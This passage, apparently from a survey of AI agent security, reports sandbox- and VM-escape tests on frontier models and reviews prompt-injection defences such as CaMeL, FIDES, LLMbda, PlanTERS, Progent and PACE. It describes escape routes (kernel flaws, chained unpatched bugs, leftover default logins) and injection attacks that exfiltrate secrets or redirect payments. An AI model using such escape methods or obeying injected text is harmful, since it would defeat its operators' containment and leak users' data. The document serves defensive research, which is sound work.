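| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
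| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 93% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. All 14 of its failed attempts ended in a sandbox crash, which the researchers attribute to the model's own attacks. Some of its advantage over Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, may come from its larger token limit, since success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.

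As in the prompt injection tests, the averages combine scenarios with very different success rates. At level 3, GPT-5 succeeded in almost every attempt at three scenarios and never in the other four. If a container has a weakness that a model knows how to exploit, the model will probably escape nearly every time.

Escaping a sandbox takes persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it gave up before running out of tokens. Its low score therefore doesn't show that the container would withstand a more persistent model. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's abilities as an agent.

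In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. With small token limits, this helped both models considerably, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main difficulty early on. With larger limits, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

The benchmark tests whether models can escape when told to, so it doesn't measure how often agents escape in practice. The researchers put a known weakness in every container and presented the task as authorised security work. Nobody was watching for attacks. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful escape in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability. A fully updated, carefully configured container would be harder to escape, and an agent with an ordinary task might never try to.

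But careful configuration is difficult even for specialists. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the file. Two of these ways used default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

### An agent against a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench leaves out attacks on hypervisors, and its public scenarios use only known flaws. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a less controlled test that included hypervisor attacks and previously unknown flaws. Dinaburg works at the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He asked the model to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on his Linux computer and read a file on the host.

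About an hour later, the host froze. The model had built an attack on a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and Dinaburg counts this as an escape, although the attack did not work cleanly. He updated the kernel, and the model got out again by combining flaws that developers had fixed, but not yet in his version of Linux. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code with only the features he needed. Over about twelve hours, the model found three unknown flaws and combined them with a fourth that his system still had.

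The test weakens the common argument that layered defences work because an attacker is unlikely to find a flaw in every layer. Extra layers still add work, but twelve hours of a model's time is a small obstacle. The test also shows that installing every available update may not be enough. Developers don't always recognise a bug as a security problem, so its fix can take a long time to reach users, while a model can read the fix as soon as it is published.

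The test ran on one researcher's computer, and he had turned off some of its protections against hardware attacks, though the final escape used software flaws. The hypervisor, QEMU, also supports many more simulated devices than Firecracker, which gives an attacker more code to search. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but that vulnerabilities remained. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) describes escapes from virtual machines at OpenAI, so the problem is not limited to Dinaburg's test.

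## What can be proved about an agent that uses tools?

Even a flawless sandbox would not have stopped the Cowork leak, because the leak used a permitted connection. Preventing such a leak requires controlling which data goes into which tool call. The harness can do this for every call it carries out, and researchers have proved theorems about harnesses designed to do so. These theorems hold whatever text the model produces, as long as their assumptions are true.

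### Information-flow labels

To prevent confused deputies, Rajani and colleagues proposed tracking where each value came from. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, does this with labels. The harness labels every piece of data and combines the labels whenever it combines data.

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, so only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Similarly, a text based on both a trusted and an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

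Before each tool call, a runtime monitor checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The first is that an action with real consequences, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data. The second is that a message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read everything in it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains hidden instructions to forward a confidential message to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, the monitor treats everything the model writes as untrusted, so it refuses to forward the message even if it doesn't recognise the attack. But it also refuses to send the summary, because the model requested that after reading the same email.

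The labels spread this far because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output. To be safe, the harness has to treat the output as depending on every part.

### Separating planning from reading

In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models, or between two conversations with one model. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns an answer, but can't call tools.

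In the email example, the harness fetches the emails and stores them in a variable. The quarantined model stores a summary of them in another variable, and the harness sends the contents of that variable to the manager. The planning model requests these steps but handles only the variables' names. The hidden text can still spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add another message.

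*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, as a concrete version of this design. The planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a policy.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the separation protects the choice of calls, while the tags protect the data in them. For example, if the user asked the agent to find the manager's address in an email, hidden text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The program would make the same calls, but a policy could stop it from sending confidential data to an address from an untrusted source. CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but a tag only describes a piece of data,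 whereas a capability in seL4 or EROS gives access to a resource.

AgentDojo is the usual benchmark for such systems. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), and its attacks are prompt injections. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% without a defence. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, and no attack within its threat model succeeded.

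*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted two attacks on CaMeL as successful. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed, which is a kind of case CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which happened to meet the scoring rule for a successful attack.

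CaMeL has no theorem comparable to those for seL4, and its designers call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so a rule covering several calls, such as a limit on total payments, is hard to express. *SPA* (2026) adds that with detailed tags, the guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

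### FIDES and direct flows

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, comes with a proof. FIDES keeps a label for the planning model's whole conversation. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later tool calls.

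Some tasks require a decision based on untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of three recent emails asks for a meeting. The design of FIDES allows the following steps:

1. The harness puts the emails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and says whether any of them asks for a meeting. The harness accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model reads the answer.
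4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The harness creates the event from that variable.

An attacker can change the answer, and so cause or prevent an event, but can't get a new instruction into the planning model's conversation. The operator has to decide whether this one bit of influence is acceptable, because it breaks the rule that actions must not depend on untrusted data.

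Costa and colleagues proved that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that a given sequence of tool calls has the same effect on public data whatever the secrets are. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public message. But explicit secrecy doesn't cover what the choice of calls reveals. If an agent reads a medical record and then opens one of two public web pages depending on the diagnosis, whoever runs the pages can learn the diagnosis, even though the agent sent none of the record's text.

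Noninterference, which the seL4 developers proved for their kernel, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents because it would essentially prohibit any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read something secret. Their own proof applies to one kind of agent loop, with any set of tools, and assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input.

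On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. The automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. They had labelled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, but an operator doesn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

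The policies greatly reduced the number of tasks completed when nobody attacked. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without policies and about 42% with policies similar to those of FIDES. FIDES with its policies completed about 50%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. The tested version of FIDES accepted free-form answers from the quarantined model, so these results don't measure how much the restricted answers in step 2 would help.

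With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policies doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points. Today's models would probably do better, but some tasks would remain impossible. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

### Noninterference for every program

Garby and colleagues wanted a theorem that would cover any agent loop, so they designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. An LLMbda program can send a message to a model, receive a reply, and copy or erase the conversation. If the model replies with code, the program can run it. Programmers can build Willison's separation from these operations by giving the untrusted text its own empty conversation.

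Every value and every conversation in LLMbda has a label. A model's reply gets the label of the conversation that produced it, and so does anything that code in the reply computes.

Garby and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. Like the seL4 proof, theirs compares two runs that differ only in data that a given observer may not see. The theorem also covers integrity, so someone who controls only the untrusted inputs can't affect a result labeled trusted.

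They call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Because a model's replies are partly random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes. A secret must not make any visible result more or less likely. The model could still guess a password by luck, but its chance of producing any particular guess doesn't depend on the real password. The theorem assumes that each reply depends only on chance and on the conversation the model received. A model service that let one user's conversation affect its replies to another user would break this assumption.

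"Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. LLMbda stops a program that breaks a policy, so someone who notices that an agent has stopped may learn something about a secret. Garby and colleagues limit how much the results of the two runs can differ:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

Here μ(q) and ν(q) are the probabilities of the visible result q in the two runs, and d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the runs don't finish. If d₁ is 10% and d₂ is 20%, the left-hand side is at most 15%. If both runs always finish, the left-hand side is zero, and each visible result has the same probability in both runs. The theorem doesn't cover how long a run takes.

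The proof uses an imaginary version of each run that skips any computation whose label the observer may not see and leaves an empty placeholder. The imaginary version contains no hidden data, so it is the same for both real runs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as either real run does, because skipping a computation can't stop the program from finishing. The probabilities of the visible results therefore have the same upper limits in both real runs, and these limits add up to at most one.

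Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They also used Lean to write the interpreter, which is the harness that calls the model, and to prove that it matches the mathematical description. The theorems therefore apply to the program that runs, much as the seL4 proofs apply to the kernel's C code. The code that contacts the model over the network is unverified.

They also studied CaMeL's interpreter and found gaps in its tracking. The tracking can miss information that a program reveals by not taking a step. CaMeL also retries when a program fails, and its tracking doesn't cover the retry code. A leak of one bit per attempt, which most guarantees of this kind tolerate, can therefore add up over many attempts. CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated other side channels. Labels protect data only in the parts of a system that track them, but these problems don't mean that the approach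 is unsound.

### Exceptions and the banking test

Noninterference alone would make many ordinary tasks impossible, so LLMbda lets a program endorse data, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. Endorsement removes the guarantee that untrusted text can't influence an action that uses that data. A second theorem shows that secrets still don't reach public results, whatever the program endorses and whatever the attacker writes.

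Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to test the language. Its planning model writes a program for the task, including any endorsements, before it reads any untrusted data. If the program fails, the model has to correct it, and error messages from real data could influence the correction. Randori therefore runs and corrects the program on simulated data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

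The test used the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo with nine attacks on each. Each of three models ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,296 runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain, so separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop it. It is therefore mainly the other 423 runs that test the labels.

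Both failures came from the same combination of task and attack, with GPT-5.2 as the model. As in CaMeL's payment case, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed endorsement, the labels blocked this attack, but they also blocked the legitimate version of the task. No rule about labels can separate the two, because the user told the agent to trust the file.

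The table gives the number of completed runs out of 48 when nobody attacked.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | Not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | Not tested | 18 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policies, and about twice as many as CaMeL does with them. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the test couldn't have detected a moderate difference between Randori and CaMeL without policies. The comparison with policies favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. CaMeL completed 37.5% of tasks here and 77% on the whole of AgentDojo, but these figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other.

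Like CaMeL, TypeGuard completes fewer tasks when its security policies are on. TypeGuard, which Garby and colleagues cite, enforces similar policies through a programming language's type system. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 after its developers switched them on. They write that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

LLMbda's guarantee covers only what happens inside the language. The bank in the test was a simulation written in LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues list real external tools as a limitation of their model. Whoever connects such tools must label the tools' data correctly and add a check before every sensitive action.

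### Security relative to a reference agent

Endorsement requires someone, or some model, to decide which exceptions are safe. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids this by changing the property to be proved. Dongol considers an assistant that answers every emailed meeting request with the user's availability. An attacker can also send a request, and the reply depends on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference while doing its job. A developer could list the permitted disclosures, but would have to write a new list for each task.

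Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two possible values of the user's secrets, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent.

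An email that tricks the assistant into sending the user's availability therefore doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same thing. If an email makes the assistant include a password reset code in its reply, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

This definition can be too permissive. For example, a task might let an outsider guess a PIN and reply "right" or "wrong". For any two PINs, some guess gets different replies, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN would still count as relatively secure. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

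### The fence theorem

Dongol's main theorem is about a fence, a monitor that takes away tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. In the worked example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and write the summary. An attacker's email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number.

Without a fence, the model may obey and request the page, which sends the number to the attacker's web server as part of the address. With a fence, the monitor revokes the web tool when it lets the email in. The model can still request the page, but the monitor refuses and the agent goes on to write the summary. The reference agent never requests the page, and the attacker sees nothing from either agent.

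The theorem extends this to every plan. If the fence revokes every tool that an injection could call, and nothing restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure and also meets the stricter definition. To prove this, Dongol matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the model makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it and the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing.

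The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's refusals. The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content must also go through the monitor. Dongol generated the proofs with help from Claude Code, and Isabelle checked all of them. The development has about 31,600 lines.

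A fence is simple, but if it revokes an agent's sending tool, the agent can't send a reply after reading an email. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too, and even a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition.

Dongol also judged 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for six the answer depends on further conditions.

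| Defence or situation | Secure | Leaks | Depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking tools | At the untrusted read; before it; with restoration only in a fresh session | Never; after the email and a secret; after the email but before the secret; with restoration while an old email remains in the conversation | An injected program changes stored data (leaks if the changes persist); an injected program reads a page that depends on a secret (leaks if the attacker sees which) |
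| Data the task discloses anyway | Four calendar assistants; a report that the plan also posts publicly | An injection adds a reset code | None |
| Budgets and approvals | The plan spends a one-message budget before the read | The injection spends the budget first; the user approves a tool | The user approves an exact message (leaks through timing) |
| Limits on particular calls | Web access to one listed address | None | A call to an internal tool (leaks if refusals are visible) |
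| Planning and quarantined models | None | No tags; tags, but the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer | Tags (leaks if refused requests are visible) |
| Marking untrusted text | None | None | Secure only if the model respects the marking |

Most of the "secure" verdicts, including those for all four calendar assistants, the public report and the listed web address, cover only the attacks that Dongol modelled. In the listed-address case, for example, a different injection could make the agent open the permitted page if a secret has one value and try to open a forbidden page if it has another. The attacker would then learn the secret from whether a request arrives.

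If the user approves the email tool, an injected message can use up the approval before the intended one goes out. Approving the exact message instead limits an injection to sending that message early.

PlanTERS excludes every agent whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, because such an agent has no fixed plan to give the reference agent. Codex and Claude Code usually work this way. The framework also excludes systems with several agents, tools whose replies depend on the request (such as a search engine), and injections that cause damage without leaking anything (for example, by deleting a file).

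### Adaptive attacks on defences outside the model

Many defences outside the model have no proven guarantees, and some let a model write part of the policy. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these defences mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made model-level defences look strong before adaptive attacks broke them.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds. An adaptive attack exploited this by describing the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. The test covered eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as both agent and rule-writer.

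Without a defence, a standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Under the standard attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 45% to 27%, and Progent used about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The researchers tried one hand-written attack and suspect its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

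*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests CoDA, a system that prevents the model from generating any tool call that the policy forbids. Adaptive attacks never succeeded when the policy was fixed before the attack. When a language model selected the policy, they succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the other three settings. Even with a fixed policy, an attacker may be able to influence which permitted actions the agent takes.

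Published success rates for attacks on such systems may also be too low. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on CaMeL, Progent and other defences, points out that when researchers develop an attack against one policy-writing model and test it on another, they measure only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve by practising on the deployed system.

### Comparison of the systems

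The task completion figures come from different models and tasks, so they show how much each system reduces task completion but not which system is best.

| System | Property proved | Main assumptions | Completed tasks | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None | The interpreter tracks all relevant data; the tool policies are right | 77%, against 84% undefended; in banking, 18 of 48 with policies and 32–34 without | That the tracking is complete |
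| FIDES | Explicit secrecy for one kind of agent loop | Correct labels and policies; a deterministic model | About 50%, against 84% undefended | What the choice of tool calls reveals |
| LLMbda, with the Randori agent | Noninterference for every program in the language | Correct labels and checks; replies depend only on the conversation and chance | In banking, 31–36 of 48 | Whether endorsed data is safe; what stopping or timing reveals; external tools |
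| PlanTERS fence | Relative security for every fixed plan | A trusted plan; a monitor on every call and untrusted read; one call per injection | Not measured; tasks that need a revoked tool fail | Agents whose model chooses each call; harm without a leak |
| Progent | None | The rules are right, including those a model writes | 27%, against 45% undefended, both under attack | Resistance to stronger adaptive attacks |

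## How can tools be built to carry little authority?

The fence in Dongol's theorem takes tools away once an agent has read untrusted text. An operator can also limit the damage earlier by applying least privilege to each tool, so that the agent's tools can't do much.

### Narrow tools and short-lived credentials

A shell can do anything its user can, and even a single command may do more than a task requires. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that `find`, which searches for files, can also run code on the files it finds. They recommend replacing it with a tool that only searches.

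The harness can also set some of a tool's arguments itself. If a function takes a customer and an order number, the harness can fill in the customer from the login instead of letting the model choose, so the model can fetch only that customer's orders. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of agents that use web services, recommends setting identity-dependent arguments this way. It also warns that a series of ordinary calls can break a rule that no single call breaks, such as a limit on how often a customer may do something. The service therefore has to check such rules at every step.

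Read-only access rules out a lot of damage, and Anthropic considers an agent that can only read a database suitable for far wider use than one that can write to it. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update can add write actions to a read-only connector to an outside service, and advises blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them.

An agent often needs the access a password gives but doesn't need to see the password. A trusted program outside the sandbox can hold the password and obtain a weaker, temporary credential for the agent. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without cancelling the user's own access. OpenAI likewise recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one service. It adds that operators need to be able to both stop an agent and cancel its tokens,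 because stopping the agent may not cancel a token already issued to another service, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way.

### An agent that answers customer email

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The table shows four versions of the agent and what each could still do if the model obeyed an attacker completely.

| Version | Tools | Remaining damage |
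|---|---|---|
| Full access | Read, send and delete any email; open any web page | Send all customers' emails to the attacker; write to anyone in the shop's name; delete messages |
| Fixed arguments | Read the current email; look up the sender's orders; reply to the address stored in the sender's account | Send that customer false information or a promise the shop can't keep |
| Fixed replies | Choose one of twenty approved replies, which ordinary code completes with order details | Send the wrong approved reply |
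| Drafts only | As with fixed arguments, but an employee sends the reply | Mislead the employee |

In the second version, the tool has to reply to the address in the customer's account and ignore any other address in the email, because anyone can forge a sender's address. An attacker who impersonates a customer then receives nothing, though the real customer may get a strange message. Replies should be plain text without links or pictures, since either could carry order details to an outside server. The harness also has to start a new conversation for each email, or one customer's data could end up in a reply to another.

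Each reduction removes a useful ability. The second version can't check a delivery company's website, and the third can't answer a question that nobody at the shop expected.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise this approach. They argue that an agent should be designed so that, once it has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns for this. Two of them, separating a planning model from a quarantined one and using a program as the plan, underlie CaMeL.

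The version with fixed replies follows the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never reads the results.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. As in CaMeL, text hidden in that data can then corrupt a planned message but can't cause another to be sent. The protection depends on what the planned tools can do. If the plan includes general commands for finding and moving files, an injection could cause them to copy sensitive files to a public drive.

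The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious file can still be counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES limit an attacker's influence in the same way. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with a similar feature. It puts the limit for a choice of three words at log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per call, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

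The remaining pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The harness turns the request into a database query and then removes the customer's words from the conversation, so they can't influence how the model presents the result.

The paper supports these patterns with arguments about ten applications, not with attack tests. It concludes that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, but that agents built for one application can. Coding agents are a hard case. The paper's safest design lets the agent see outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without explanations or examples and perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. This would make the agent much less useful to most programmers.

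### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. The shop's full-access agent has all three. Meta discusses a similar email agent and suggests three remedies: accept email only from trusted senders, remove access to private data, or restrict sending to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked. The first two wouldn't work for the shop, because its customers are strangers and their orders are private, so it is left with restricting what the agent sends.

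An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal documents.

The rule is easy to apply but crude, since it doesn't measure how much an agent can do with each property. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and reports no test results for it. It also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted input could still delete a production database by accident.

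### Progent's rules for each task

The email agent's limits are the same for every message, whereas a policy system can adapt its limits to each task. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

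An attacker would like the policy to expand too. The version of Progent from May 2026 therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a program that checks whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can't grow without it, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policy. This guarantee is narrow because it doesn't ensure that the first policy was right or that the approver will choose well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's written answers, which involve no tool call.

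In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. (The test by Narisetty and colleagues, in which Progent reduced task completion much more, used a much smaller model.) Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee contributed nothing to the results. The first policy alone reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero with human review, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address.

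### PACE and the origin of a request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on where each part of a tool call came from. Its system makes two checks just before a call runs. The authority check compares the call's effects with rights derived from the user's authenticated request, and nothing a model writes can add to those rights. The path check uses a record of where data came from to find routes by which untrusted text or a secret could reach a harmful action, then cuts them, usually by blocking the call.

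Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in another 14. Across the full benchmarks, it reduced agents' task performance by at most three percentage points. An adaptive search for attacks succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, although 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

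Progent did much worse than PACE in some of these tests. On MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions, attacks on the agent using gpt-5.6-luna succeeded up to 87% of the time without a defence, 46% with Progent and 3% with PACE. Progent's policy-writing model treats tool descriptions as trustworthy, which may explain the difference.

PACE's strongest guarantee applies to a configuration that the experiments did not include. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone reduced task completion from 77% to 14%. The tested configuration therefore lets a call proceed if the authority check approves it, even when the path check has blocked it. This raised completion to 67%, but the theorem about cutting paths doesn't cover calls allowed in this way. On a sample from another benchmark, the tested configuration reduced task completion from 67% to 33%.

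### Who writes the policy?

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's permissions have to be inferred from a request in ordinary language. "Comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" implies permission only to open one page on a site for managing software projects and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while the conversation may already contain untrusted text. Starting a new conversation would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

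A policy written in advance for many tasks tends to be too broad. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Narrower rules would prevent this but could block legitimate work. In the tests in *The Agent in the Middle*, interfaces that were harder to exploit could also lose functions that users needed. OpenAI warns that people who find controls too restrictive may switch to tools with fewer controls.

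If a model writes the policy for each task, the policy is only as reliable as the model. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell such tools apart unless they already knew which ones to trust. PACE doesn't use a model to decide rights, but its developers had to describe each tool's effects and prepare policies for each benchmark.

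Progent also lets an organisation combine the two by writing fixed rules that take priority over the model's, so the model can't allow anything they forbid. This seems a sensible division of work, because people need to write only the few rules that hold for every task, and those rules limit what the model's mistakes can allow.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

A policy based on the user's request also depends on the harness correctly identifying what the user said. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary, a step known as compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. A policy system that reads the latest user message would therefore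 treat the summary as the user's request, including anything it repeats from an attacker's document.

Progent normally keeps the policy from the first request and refines it. Agents restricted to that first policy completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 using a version of Progent modified for the study to write a new policy for each request.

In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and listed a different account, but it contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). The rate was 59% when a stronger model wrote the policies. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed the payment.

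A better summary can't fully solve this problem. Let p_L be the probability that the policy accepts an account number from a legitimate document, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that sees only the text, and not who wrote it,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if somebody always could. If the forgery is perfect, the system has to accept both equally often. Two recent OpenAI models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but an account number in a plausible notice contains little for a model to flag.

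The proposed fix adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged through compaction. The policy-writing model then receives all of the user's messages in order. If any are missing or altered, it receives nothing and the policy allows no calls. In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded when policies were based on the summary, and none succeeded with the fix, even though the agent could still read the summary and did.

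These tests replayed benchmark sessions and did not run the fix inside a commercial harness. The fix can't help if the user tells the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026, so the model that reviews Codex's actions no longer treats summaries as the user's words.

### Human approval

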